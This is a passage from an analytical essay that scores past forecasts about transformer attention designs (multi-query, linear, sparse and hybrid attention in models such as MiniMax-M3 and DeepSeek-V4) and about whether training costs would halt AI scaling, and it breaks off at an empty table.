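Ranking the designs by cache size alone would have predicted the wrong winner. Multi-query attention has the smallest cache in the first table, less than half that of latent attention, but most developers preferred designs that store more and lose less quality. Ease of use also matters. Latent attention requires custom chip code and a non-standard system to run the model, according to *Virtual Head Attention* (2026), and grouped-query attention remains more common.

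### Different remedies in 2026

Developers have since worked on the other factors in the cache formula. In the smallest Gemma 4 model, which Google released in April 2026 for phones and similar devices, only the first 15 of 35 layers compute their own keys and values. The other 20 reuse those of earlier layers. *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, by Raschka, reports that this saves 2.7 gigabytes on texts of about 128,000 tokens. The same model still uses Shazeer's original design, multi-query attention. ZAYA1-8B, from the company Zyphra, compresses queries as well as keys and values and performs attention directly on the compressed numbers, which reduces both arithmetic and memory. Other models keep fewer tokens or read only some of them.

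A forecaster with the formula could have listed most of these options in 2019, which is a success for the method. Developers were still designing around the bottleneck seven years later. However, developers who faced it in the same year chose different remedies, and often combined several.

### Erdil's forecast of uneven computation

In January 2025, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI published the essay "How has DeepSeek improved the Transformer architecture?". It explained latent attention, DeepSeek's changes to mixtures of experts, and multi-token prediction, in which a model learns to predict several tokens ahead. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) notes that the essay appeared three days before DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1.

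Erdil reportedly called these improvements obvious in retrospect, though hindsight bias may have influenced that judgement. He also reportedly said a likely next step was to use more computation on some tokens than on others. DeepSeek-V3 sends every token through the same number of layers and experts, whether the token completes a familiar phrase or the answer to a difficult sum. A model that varied its computation might use more layers or experts for the difficult token and fewer for the easy one.

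None of the new designs that Raschka describes from spring 2026 gives some tokens more computation than others. The closest is Laguna XS.2, a coding model from the company Poolside, which varies computation between layers. Thirty of its 40 layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens, and these have more query heads than the ten layers that cover the whole text, but every token gets the same allocation. ZAYA1-8B also treats tokens equally, sending each to exactly one routed expert. Raschka covers only a few releases, so another developer may already have built what Erdil had in mind. Reasoning models such as R1 do spend more computation on some questions than on others, but by writing more tokens, which requires no change to the architecture.

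### Score

In his 2019 paper, Shazeer proposed a method and said he expected it to enable wider use of attention where speed matters. Erdil's statement is closer to a forecast, but it is much vaguer.

| Point | Shazeer, 2019 | Mark | Erdil, 2025 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Rereading keys and values limits the speed of generation | 1 | Models spend as much computation on easy tokens as on hard ones | open |
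| Direction | Heads share keys and values, so the model stores less | 1 | Computation varies between tokens | open |
| Design | One shared set, where most developers chose several | ½ | None reported | 0 |
| Date | None | 0 | None reported | 0 |
| Effect on capability | Faster generation and wider use, but no new ability | 0 | None reported | 0 |

Shazeer has 2½ points out of 5, and he later helped build one of the models that used his design. Erdil has no points yet and can earn at most 2.

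## The forecast end of full attention

Sharing or compressing keys and values reduces the memory needed to store each earlier token, but the model still compares every new token with all the earlier ones, so the total number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Many researchers therefore expected full attention to be replaced by efficient attention, meaning designs whose computation or memory grows more slowly with text length. Researchers have published such designs since 2019. Most large developers did not use them until 2025 and 2026, when they adopted several different ones but kept full attention in parts of many models.

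### Why quadratic cost looked decisive

To process one token that follows n others, full attention in a layer of width d does about 2nd multiplications, half of them to score the earlier tokens and half to average their values. The rest of the layer does about 12d², as in the transformer of 2017. The two are equal when

n = 6d

In a model with a width of 8,192, attention takes more arithmetic than everything else combined once a text exceeds about 49,000 tokens. At a million tokens, it takes 20 times as much. Faster chips help only a little, because once attention dominates, a tenfold increase in speed allows a text only about three times as long for the same money. Anyone who wants to keep lengthening texts must eventually stop comparing every pair of tokens. This argument can't be used to predict when, because that depends on the length of the texts people want to process.

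Most replacements for full attention from 2019 to 2021 took one of two approaches. The first, sparse attention, skips most comparisons between tokens. Longformer and BigBird, both from 2020, compared most tokens only with their neighbours and a few global tokens, which were compared with every token. Others, such as Reformer, grouped tokens with similar content and compared them only within the group.

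Linear attention instead changes the formula so that the model never has to go back to individual tokens. Full attention weights each earlier value v(i) by the exponential of a dot product, exp(q · k(i)), and then divides by the total. Linear attention replaces the exponential with a product of two separately transformed lists, φ(q) · φ(k(i)). Leaving out the division, the output is

sum of v(i) × (φ(k(i)) · φ(q)) = (sum of v(i) φ(k(i))ᵀ) φ(q)

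The bracket on the right doesn't contain the query, so the model can keep it as a running total, S, and add one term for each new token. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, S has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers per head, however long the text. This makes the model a kind of recurrent network, with S as its hidden state. But thousands of tokens share the same 16,384 numbers, so the model can no longer look up any one token exactly.

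By mid-2023, none of these designs had replaced the standard transformer outside a few niches. The formula above suggests one reason. GPT-3 had a width of 12,288 and handled 2,048 tokens, so attention's quadratic arithmetic added less than 3% to the arithmetic in the rest of the model. A developer who eliminated it would have saved almost nothing and risked a worse model. Wider models also moved the crossover to longer inputs, so the growth of language models made quadratic arithmetic less pressing for several years. The problem looked more urgent in the small models that academic researchers could afford to train, since at a width of 512 the crossover comes at about 3,000 tokens.

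### FlashAttention: the same result with less memory

Quadratic memory use was a more immediate obstacle than quadratic arithmetic. The usual program calculated the full table of scores, wrote it to the chip's main memory, and read it back to turn the scores into weights. For a text of 131,072 tokens, the table has 17 billion entries. At two bytes per entry, that is 34 gigabytes for one attention head in one layer.

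The table seemed unavoidable because each weight depends on the total for its whole row. In 2022, Tri Dao and colleagues published FlashAttention, a program that avoids storing the table by working through the keys in blocks. For one query and one block s, it calculates

W(s) = sum of exp(score) over the block

o(s) = weighted average of the values in the block

Combining the blocks gives exactly the result of full attention:

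output = sum of W(s) × o(s) ÷ sum of W(s)

For example, if one block has a total weight of 3 and an average value of 10, and another has a total weight of 1 and an average value of 2, the output is (3 × 10 + 1 × 2) ÷ 4 = 8. The program keeps only a running total, a running average, and the largest score so far, which it uses to prevent the exponentials from overflowing. It can therefore discard each block's scores before it starts the next. A block fits in the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units. During training, the program recalculates the scores for the backward pass, which is quicker than fetching them.

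Memory use now grows in proportion to text length. The number of comparisons still grows quadratically, but the program runs faster because moving the table had taken longer than the arithmetic. Researchers had already shown in 2021 that attention does not need quadratic memory, and FlashAttention made this practical on GPUs.

FlashAttention is a serious problem for the forecast. An engineer in 2020 could have correctly identified quadratic memory as a bottleneck that would soon limit transformers, but the remedy was a better program for the existing architecture. Trained models can use FlashAttention without retraining because it gives the same answers apart from rounding. It reduced the time and memory full attention needed while competing architectures were still catching up, and further tuning raised the standard a replacement had to meet.

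### Mamba and the hybrids

In 2023 Albert Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba, the best-known attempt to do without attention altogether. Mamba is a state-space model, which carries a fixed-size summary of the text from token to token, as a recurrent network does. An earlier state-space model, S4, updated its summary by the same rule at every token. Mamba's rule depends on the token, so the model can learn to retain a name and ignore a filler word.

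Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, a survey by researchers at Alibaba, give the update for the later Mamba-2. Each head stores a table of numbers, H:

H(t) = a(t) × H(t − 1) + b(t) u(t)ᵀ

r(t) = H(t)ᵀ c(t)

Here u(t) is the new input, b(t) determines where in the table the model writes it, c(t) determines what it reads out, and the single number a(t) determines how much of the old table survives. The amount that token i contributes to the output at token t is then

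(c(t) · b(i)) × a(i + 1) × … × a(t) × u(i)

This resembles attention, with c(t) · b(i) acting as the match between a query and a key, but the product of the a's makes old tokens fade. If a is always 0.99, a token keeps about 37% of its weight after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. The model can keep tokens for longer by raising a toward 1, but the table then fills with other material. As with the minGRU networks described earlier, chips can process the whole text in parallel during training.

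The table doesn't grow with the text, which removes both the quadratic arithmetic and the growing cache. Its fixed size is also its main weakness, because the model cannot retrieve an individual token once it has blended that token with others. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a good average score for predicting text can hide large differences in recall. A developer could therefore find Mamba and a transformer equal on this usual measure and discover the difference in recall only after training a large model.

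Hybrids combine the two kinds of layer. Jamba, from 2024, has about one full-attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, so it keeps exact lookup with a fraction of the compute and memory. Griffin uses roughly two recurrent blocks for each block of local attention, and Falcon-H1 runs attention and state-space heads side by side within a layer. Designers have to find the right ratio by experiment, because the formulas for compute and memory show only that using less full attention saves both, not how little is enough.

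### The Frankle–Rush wager

Two researchers made a bet on this question. Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, bet that "a Transformer-like model" would still lead on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Sasha Rush, of Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, bet against it. The quoted wording is from Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market that mirrors the bet.

Rush took his side because S4 was doing well on some tasks and he hoped that a small laboratory could still invent something new. He had also just reviewed five years of transformer research and concluded that nothing important in the core design had changed. When Potts (2022) asked him about the bet that October in *Podcast episode*, Rush replied, "I think I'm going to lose this bet". He reasoned that builders of very large models must assemble chips and software years ahead, so they avoid major changes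 even if a better architecture exists. Chipmakers would also build the transformer into their hardware, making alternatives even harder to try. Engineering and economic constraints can therefore support a forecast that the transformer will survive as well as one that it will be replaced, depending on whether the forecaster counts the cost of changing a model or the cost of running it.

Forecasters have generally favoured Frankle. The table combines Manifold's odds with those for a similar Metaculus question from 2024, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art …*, by the users will_aldred and elifland.

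| Date | Site | Probability that transformers still lead |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Metaculus, 13 forecasters | 72% |
| February 2025 | Metaculus, 16 forecasters | 90% |
| August 2025 | Manifold | 56% |
| October 2025 | Metaculus, 19 forecasters | 98% |
| April 2026 | Manifold | 64% |

The forecasts on the two sites differed by about 40 percentage points in autumn 2025. The wording does not explain the gap, because the Metaculus question omits "-like" and should, if anything, be harder for transformers to satisfy. Few people forecast on Metaculus, and Manifold traders bet with play money, so neither figure deserves much weight.

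The more important uncertainty is what counts as "Transformer-like". One Manifold user asked about hybrids such as Jamba. Another thought they would count if the added parts were not breakthroughs on their own, but neither user decides the outcome. A third said that Rush accepts a mixture of experts as long as the experts are part of a transformer. Rush told Potts that he was unsure how to treat a diffusion model made of transformer blocks and would have to ask Frankle.

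Hybrids could reasonably be counted as transformers or not. They keep attention layers, and their makers usually describe them as descendants of the transformer. But in some of them, three quarters of the layers carry a fixed-size state, the feature that attracted Rush to S4. The bet remained open in October 2026. Frankle will almost certainly win if hybrids count as transformers. Otherwise, the result may depend on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google whose architectures are secret.

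### MiniMax's two reversals

The Chinese company MiniMax adopted efficient attention, abandoned it, and adopted a different form within 18 months. It published its reasons, which makes it the best-documented example of how a developer weighs full attention's quadratic compute requirement.

MiniMax released its first large hybrid in January 2025. Most layers used Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention, and the rest used full attention. *MiniMax-01* (2025) compares several hybrids with 1 and 3 billion parameters, including versions with full attention in every eighth layer. It also tests sliding windows of 256 to 1,024 tokens, in which a token can attend only to the most recent tokens. It leaves out larger windows because they trained more slowly than Lightning Attention. MiniMax used its hybrid design again in M1, a reasoning model.

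MiniMax went back to full attention in all 62 layers of M2, released in October 2025. Haohai Sun, who led the model's pre-training, explained the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Sun accepted that, in theory, linear attention takes less compute than full attention beyond only a few thousand tokens, but said the main difficulty was finding out how it affected the model's quality.

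In early small-scale trials, the hybrids matched full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, which covered general knowledge, mathematics and reading long documents. But at larger scale they were clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several pieces of information. The team devised a test for this weakness that took less compute, then improved the hybrid until the gap seemed to close. Nobody knew whether the new test would still predict performance in a larger model, or whether there were other weaknesses that it did not measure.

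Sun gave several reasons why more testing would not easily settle this. Harder tasks need far more computation before a difference can be distinguished from chance. A change in the training data can reverse the result of an earlier comparison. Some problems appear only at full scale, such as the serious trouble the team had with numerical precision while training M1 with reinforcement learning.

Full attention also had better software support. Many linear designs spend so much time moving data that the arithmetic units sit idle even during training. Running them cheaply for customers would require new ways to store the state at low precision, to reuse work on prompts with the same opening, and to let a fast draft model propose tokens for the main model to check. Sun thought all three problems could be solved, but developers using full attention already had solutions.

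MiniMax also tried sliding windows in M2, continuing the training of existing models for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens in many configurations. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports the results.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding the commonest words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
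| Finding the commonest words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Retrieving several facts, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translating from material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

A team that looked only at the first three rows would have concluded that the windows did not hurt performance. The drop from 90 to 72 is the most striking result on long texts, but it comes from a single task in a larger set, and fact retrieval dropped much less. The comparison was also less clear after fine-tuning, when full attention did better at repairing software (54.7 against 50.2) and in simulated telecom support (32.5 against 21.0), but worse in simulated retail support (62.3 against 67.5).

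Other developers had more success with windows. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, found that hybrids with sliding windows matched or beat full attention if they had attention sinks, which are learned terms that let a head give little or no weight to any token. Sun wrote that missing sinks did not explain MiniMax's failure. According to Sun, heads that retrieve distant information form early in training, and MiniMax had introduced the windows too late for the model to adjust. Both results could be right, since a design may work when a model learns with it from the start but fail when it is added later.

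Despite the reversal, Sun expected efficient attention to return, predicting that "the benefits of linear and sparse attention will gradually emerge" as texts grow longer and GPU computing power grows more slowly. MiniMax's M3, released in June 2026, uses sparse attention in 57 of its 60 layers.

### How M3 skips most of the text

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the new design. The model divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small extra component, the index, roughly scores every earlier token and rates each block by its highest-scoring token. The model then applies ordinary attention to the best 16 blocks (2,048 tokens), always including the current token's block. It selects blocks separately for each group of query heads.

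The index either selects a block or does not, so the usual training signal cannot improve it. The researchers instead train the index to match the weights that the main attention gives to the selected tokens. The model uses full attention at first, while the index learns, so that the model does not train on random selections.

Hardware shaped the choice to select whole blocks rather than individual tokens. Selecting tokens would be more precise, but the data would be scattered and a GPU would handle it less efficiently. A program that loops over the queries and fetches the blocks each one selected performs about 16 FLOPs per byte, compared with about 85 if it loops over the blocks and gathers all the queries that selected each one.

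The savings follow from two formulas. For a text of N tokens, the FLOPs per layer are

full attention = 2 × query heads × head dimension × N²

sparse attention = key-value heads × index width × N² + 4 × query heads × head dimension × N × 2,048

The first term of the sparse formula contains N² because the index still compares each token with every earlier one. The trial model had 64 query heads, 4 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. With an index width of 128, the formula reproduces the 28.4-fold saving that Lai and colleagues report for a million tokens, and it also gives the other rows of the table.

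| Text length in tokens | Saving in attention FLOPs | Share of the remaining FLOPs spent on the index |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 6.4 times | 20% |
| 131,072 | 16 times | 50% |
| 1,048,576 | 28.4 times | 89% |
| No limit | 32 times | 100% |

The saving can thus never exceed a factor of 32, and computation for very long texts still grows quadratically with length, because MiniMax has made the comparisons much faster but has not eliminated them. The model also has to keep the whole KV cache, since it might select any block for a later token. In practice, the gains were smaller than the formula suggests because selecting and gathering blocks takes time. On Nvidia H800 chips, the model read a million-token prompt 14.2 times as fast as with full attention and generated text 7.6 times as fast.

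Lai and colleagues tested the quality of models with 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active, each trained on 3 trillion tokens. They trained one model with sparse attention from scratch. They trained another with full attention for 2.6 trillion tokens, then switched it to sparse attention for the remaining 400 billion.

| Test | Full attention | Sparse from scratch | Converted to sparse |
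|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 67.7 | 66.6 | 66.1 |
| Retrieval, 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
| Retrieval, 128,000 tokens (RULER) | 72.0 | – | 72.1 |
| Finding and ranking passages, 128,000 tokens (HELMET) | 34.6 | – | 32.5 |

The results at 128,000 tokens follow additional training on long texts. They are much better than those for sliding windows in M2, which makes sense because a learned selection can find distant facts that a fixed window excludes. But the main comparisons reach only 128,000 tokens, while the largest savings apply to a million. Lai and colleagues measured performance on agent tasks, such as writing software over many steps, only by how well the models predicted the text of those tasks. Some of the tests had already failed to expose the weaknesses of MiniMax's first hybrid. M3 has 428 billion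 parameters, about four times as many as the trial models. MiniMax trusted the design enough to release M3, but outsiders cannot compare it with an otherwise identical model that uses full attention.

The trial model also helps explain the timing. For each new token, its attention does about 1.3 million FLOPs per earlier token, and its active parameters need 12 billion FLOPs, so attention uses more compute than the rest of the model after about 9,000 tokens. For Llama 3 70B, a dense model, the crossover was about 53,000 tokens. Mixtures of experts reduced the compute needed by the rest of the model, so attention's quadratic growth began to dominate at context lengths in ordinary use. Someone who considered only attention would have missed this, because the change came from a different part of the model.

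### DeepSeek's compressed and sparse attention

DeepSeek faced the same limit, and its 2025 model, V3.2, combined latent attention, the compressed cache described earlier, with a small index that scores each earlier token. All query heads then attend to the same individual tokens, whereas in M3 each group of heads selects its own blocks.

The company's researchers explain the next step in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). They argue that quadratic cost had become a fundamental limit on reasoning models, which write long chains of text before they answer, and on agents that work through many documents. V4 therefore shortens the list of entries before it searches them. In its compressed sparse layers, it merges every m tokens into one entry, scores the entries, and attends only to the best. The score of entry s is

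score(s) = sum over index heads of weight × max(0, query · key(s))

Other layers merge many more tokens into each entry and attend to all the entries. V4 alternates between the two kinds. A token cannot attend to a compressed entry for its own unfinished block, so each layer also keeps a window of recent tokens uncompressed.

For example, if m were 4, a text of a million tokens would have 250,000 entries. The index would still score all of them for each new token, so the total number of comparisons here also grows with the square of the text's length, but is smaller by a factor of m.

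DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's FLOPs per generated token and 10% of its cache, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of the FLOPs and 7% of the cache. The V4 cache is about 2% the size of the cache in a common design with eight key-value heads. Some of these savings come from lower numerical precision rather than the architecture. V4 stores most of the cache in one byte per number instead of two, and does its index calculations with four-bit numbers.

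Even with these savings, Pope's forecast that much longer texts would be prohibitively expensive remains open. DeepSeek says V4 can routinely handle a million tokens, but other companies already offered that length when Pope spoke, and his doubts were about texts far longer than that.

DeepSeek has since changed the design again. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 40 layers. The first two use sliding windows, and the other 38 use a new version of compressed sparse attention. According to Tan and colleagues, some layers reuse keys, values or selections from earlier layers, so they don't have to repeat the search. DeepSeek still classes V4 as a transformer, which gives Frankle some support in the dispute over the wager.

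### What developers were using by September 2026

Tan and colleagues inventoried 59 releases from 14 families of language models, covering 2022 to 22 September 2026. They could classify all but one release. They counted a model as a hybrid if it combined different kinds of attention or memory.

| Period | Releases classified | Hybrids | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 9 | 36% |
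| 2026, to 22 September | 27 | 17 | 63% |

The increase is large, but the table does not measure how fast full attention is disappearing, because most hybrids still contain some full-attention layers and a model with only sparse attention does not count as a hybrid. Tan and colleagues chose the releases by hand, did not weight them by use, and included several from the same family. They work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models in the inventory.

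Their second comparison better shows what had survived. It covers 11 of the highest-scoring open models on a public index on 22 September 2026. The models fall into seven groups by attention design.

| Attention design | Models |
|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | K2-Horizon |
| Full attention and sliding windows | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
| Full attention and linear attention | Qwen3.8-2.4T, Qwen3.8-27B, Kimi K3 |
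| Full attention and sparse attention | MiniMax-M3 |
| Sparse attention only | GLM-5.3 |
| Compressed attention, partly sparse | DeepSeek-V4 Pro, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
| Sparse attention and linear attention | GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |

Only one of the eleven models relies entirely on full attention, so the forecast was right that builders of large models would no longer use it in every layer. But six of the eleven still use it in at least one layer. Every model can also look up individual tokens or compressed groups of them, unlike Mamba, which relies only on a fixed-size state.

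Tan and colleagues conclude that designs are diversifying rather than converging, which counts against the view that shared constraints lead developers to the same design. For all these companies, the computation needed for full attention grew with the square of the text's length, and their engineers could read one another's papers. Yet the Qwen models Alibaba released in August 2026 used two different designs, one combining linear attention with full attention and the other combining it with sparse attention. MiniMax moved away from linear attention while Alibaba was moving towards it. The companies may have had different customers, software or training data, which would have favoured different designs, or several designs may work about equally well. In either case, knowing the constraint would not have been enough to choose among them.

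### Score

The general argument from quadratic cost has no single author or date. Scoring the 2019 to 2021 papers as a group would be too generous, because a judge could pick the designs that resemble those in use today and ignore the rest. Rush's side of the wager and Sun's statement about M2 are specific enough to score.

| Point | Rush, 2022 | Mark | Sun, 2025 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | None in the proposition | 0 | Texts grow faster than affordable computing power | 1 |
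| Direction | A different kind of architecture replaces the transformer | open | Models move to efficient attention | 1 |
| Design | None in the proposition | 0 | Linear or sparse attention, without choosing between them | ½ |
| Date | 1 January 2027 | open | "Gradually" | 0 |
| Effect on capability | The new architecture leads on most language benchmarks | open | No new ability | 0 |

Rush can earn at most 3 points and was already expecting in 2022 to lose. Sun has 2½ points for a forecast about a technique that MiniMax had used before and was still developing.

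## Forecasts that cost would halt scaling and force new methods

Sun's forecast about attention assumed that affordable computing power would grow too slowly to keep up with longer texts. Other forecasters had already applied this argument to training as a whole, expecting the cost of the largest models to rise so fast that developers would soon have to stop scaling and find cheaper methods. Three of these forecasts, from 2018, 2020 and 2022, start from what a developer can pay, so they test the economic half of the claim.

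### Growth rates, ceilings and dates

All three drew on a 2018 analysis by OpenAI. The computation used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in about six years, from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. It had doubled every 3.4 or 3.5 months, which is about elevenfold growth a year.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could pay for this. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. Computation was becoming ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so by his calculation the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. For the US government he assumed $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak.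 Companies would then drop out after 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government after five or six. Hardware that made computation a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years. (A footnote inverts a growth rate, which makes the periods slightly too long. The corrected range for companies is 3.5 to 4.2 years.)

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* that halving a network's error takes, in theory, at least 16 times as much computation. Error falls at best with the square root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The network needs more parameters than examples, so it also needs four times as many parameters, and training computation is proportional to the product of the two. Drawing on 1,058 papers, they estimated that in practice, computation on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition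 test, rose with the ninth power of performance, so halving the error took 2⁹ = 512 times as much.

They then estimated the cost of reducing the ImageNet error from 11.5% to 5%. Their more favourable formula gave 100,000 times the computation, at a cost of about $100 billion. This estimate depends heavily on the exponent relating computation to error. An exponent of 9 gives (11.5 ÷ 5)⁹, or about 1,800 times the computation, at a cost of roughly $2 billion. The published figure matches an exponent of about 14, which comes from a rougher measure of hardware use in the same paper.

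In *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report for the Georgetown University think tank CSET, Lohn and Musser priced computation at $450 per petaFLOPS-day, or one day at 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second. On the OpenAI trendline, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have needed about a million petaFLOPS-days and cost $450 million. They compared the trendline's later costs with those of famous scientific projects, and calculated that by the end of 2025 a single training run would occupy every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years.

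| Forecast | Assumed growth | Spending ceiling | Date | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey | Doubling every 3.5 months | $20 billion for a company, $200 billion for a state | 2022 to mid-2024, or 2028 with much cheaper hardware | The trend ends |
| Thompson and colleagues | About tenfold a year up to 2019 | None stated | "Soon" | Far more efficient methods, or stagnation |
| Lohn and Musser | Doubling every 3.4 months | Several comparisons, from $3.5 billion to US GDP | Early 2025 at the latest | More work on efficiency and on specific applications |

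### How the date depends on the ceiling

Lohn and Musser's dates follow from one formula:

months until the ceiling = doubling time × log₂(ceiling ÷ starting cost)

The search for the Higgs boson cost about $13.25 billion, or 29.4 times the starting cost of $450 million. Reaching that level would take 4.9 doublings, or 16.6 months, which puts the date at May 2023.

However, the starting cost came from the trendline, and nobody had trained such a model. The same report estimates that a trillion-parameter model Nvidia researchers outlined in 2021 would cost only $19.2 million. Costs have also risen more slowly since then, by 3.5 times a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, or a doubling every 6.6 months. The last column uses the $19.2 million starting cost and this slower growth rate instead.

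| Ceiling | Amount | Date in the 2022 report | Date with the lower start and slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 | February 2026 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 | March 2027 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 | January 2030 |
| US GDP | about $25 trillion | June 2026 | 2033 |

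At the old growth rate, raising the spending ceiling tenfold postpones the date when costs reach it by only 11 months, so Lohn and Musser had some reason not to worry about the exact amount. Cheaper chips would not delay the date much either. If computing per dollar doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP in May 2027 instead of June 2026. At the slower growth rate, a tenfold higher ceiling postpones the date by 22 months, so a forecaster has to know the budget much more accurately.

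### The trend broke before the money ran out

All three forecasts were right that growth would slow. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, less than half the earlier yearly factor. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, or 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days. The old trend would have reached more than 5 billion petaFLOPS-days by that month, roughly a thousand times as much.

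But cost ceilings probably did not cause the slowdown. At the 2022 report's price, Grok 4 would have cost about $2.6 billion, less than the lowest ceiling in the table. Growth had slowed long before Grok 4. GPT-3, released in 2020, took 3,640 petaFLOPS-days, only about twice as many as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Lohn and Musser noted that it fell well below the trendline, which implied 20,000. They thought GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million, and large companies could easily have spent several times that. The early trend may have been easy to sustain because it started so low, with AlexNet training on two GPUs for less than a week.

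Carey's scepticism still looks better than the forecast Greg Brockman of OpenAI gave to a committee of the US House of Representatives. According to Carey, Brockman said the trend in computation would continue for another five years on proven hardware, which would have meant growth of about 145,000-fold. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. That is about 125 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero used.

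### Budgets that grew with the results

The forecasters were much further off on how much money would become available. Amazon alone expects capital spending of $220 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*), more than Carey thought the US government could put into one experiment. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend $720–740 billion. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

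These sums pay for buildings and chips that last for years and also serve customers, so they are not the cost of a training run. No public estimate shows a single run costing $20 billion. Yet Carey based his ceiling for a company on one year's research budget, and Amazon's yearly capital spending is now 11 times that amount. AI developers' own computing bills have grown too. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

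The precedents help explain the error. Governments funded Apollo and the Higgs search without expecting to earn the money back, but a better language model can earn revenue that funds the next one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Carey considered the possibility that AI might pay for its own growth, but only as an extreme case in which the whole economy grew tenfold a year. Much less growth than that was enough to raise the ceiling on spending.

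Budgets may soon limit scaling again. In the first nine months of 2026, the same four companies invested $496.7 billion, almost all of the $498 billion in cash their operations produced, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. They are also borrowing more. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that such companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027.

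In a new forecast based on this pressure, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips, measured by computing power, at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share would grow to about 80% within five years. They could then keep quadrupling only if total capital spending more than doubled every year from a base of about $1 trillion, which would require AI to speed up economic growth dramatically. The argument has the same form as Carey's and could fail in the same way if revenue grows faster than expected.

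### More efficiency, and more computation as well

The forecasters expected more work on efficiency, and developers did a great deal of it. Mixtures of experts, smaller caches and sparse attention all reduce the cost of a given model. Training image classifiers also came to require less chip-time. A leading classifier in 2019 took about 1,000 TPUs six days to train, according to Thompson and colleagues. By early 2022 the best classifier took 512 TPUs two days, according to Lohn and Musser. That is about a sixth of the chip-time, though the chips may have differed. More recently, Epoch AI estimates, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Better software probably accounts for some of the difference, and chips with faster memory may account for the rest.

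Developers adopted cheaper methods but also kept scaling and spent more, because a saving on each calculation makes a larger model affordable. Lohn and Musser had expected a partial move away from the "dominant strategy" of using more computation, and they advised governments to invest in researchers rather than try to outspend rivals on computing power. A government that followed this advice in 2022 would probably have bought too few chips.

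### The defence that these were conditional statements

The forecasters all argued that if computation kept growing at the old rate, its cost would pass a given amount by a given date, so growth would have to slow. None of them predicted that anyone would pay the impossible bills in their tables. Thompson and colleagues wrote that they did not expect anyone to carry out the computation they projected. Carey called his figures upper bounds and allowed that the growth could end earlier. Lohn and Musser expected growth to slow rather than stop abruptly, and thought the slowdown might already have begun.

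The reply is right about the arithmetic. If a trend leads to an impossible bill, something must change, but that could be the growth rate, the price of computation, the budget or the method. Carey concluded only that the trend would end, so the defence covers almost everything he claimed. The other two forecasts went further and predicted a change of method. Thompson and colleagues called for "fundamental rearchitecting" or a move to other kinds of machine learning. In practice, growth slowed, budgets rose, and most leading developers kept training versions of the transformer on ever more computation.

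### Epoch AI's physical limits for 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI concluded that training runs could physically keep growing fourfold a year through 2030, reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOPs, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. It left open whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required. The table gives the four limits it considered, with chips counted as equivalents of Nvidia's H100.

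| Limit | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest training run, in FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
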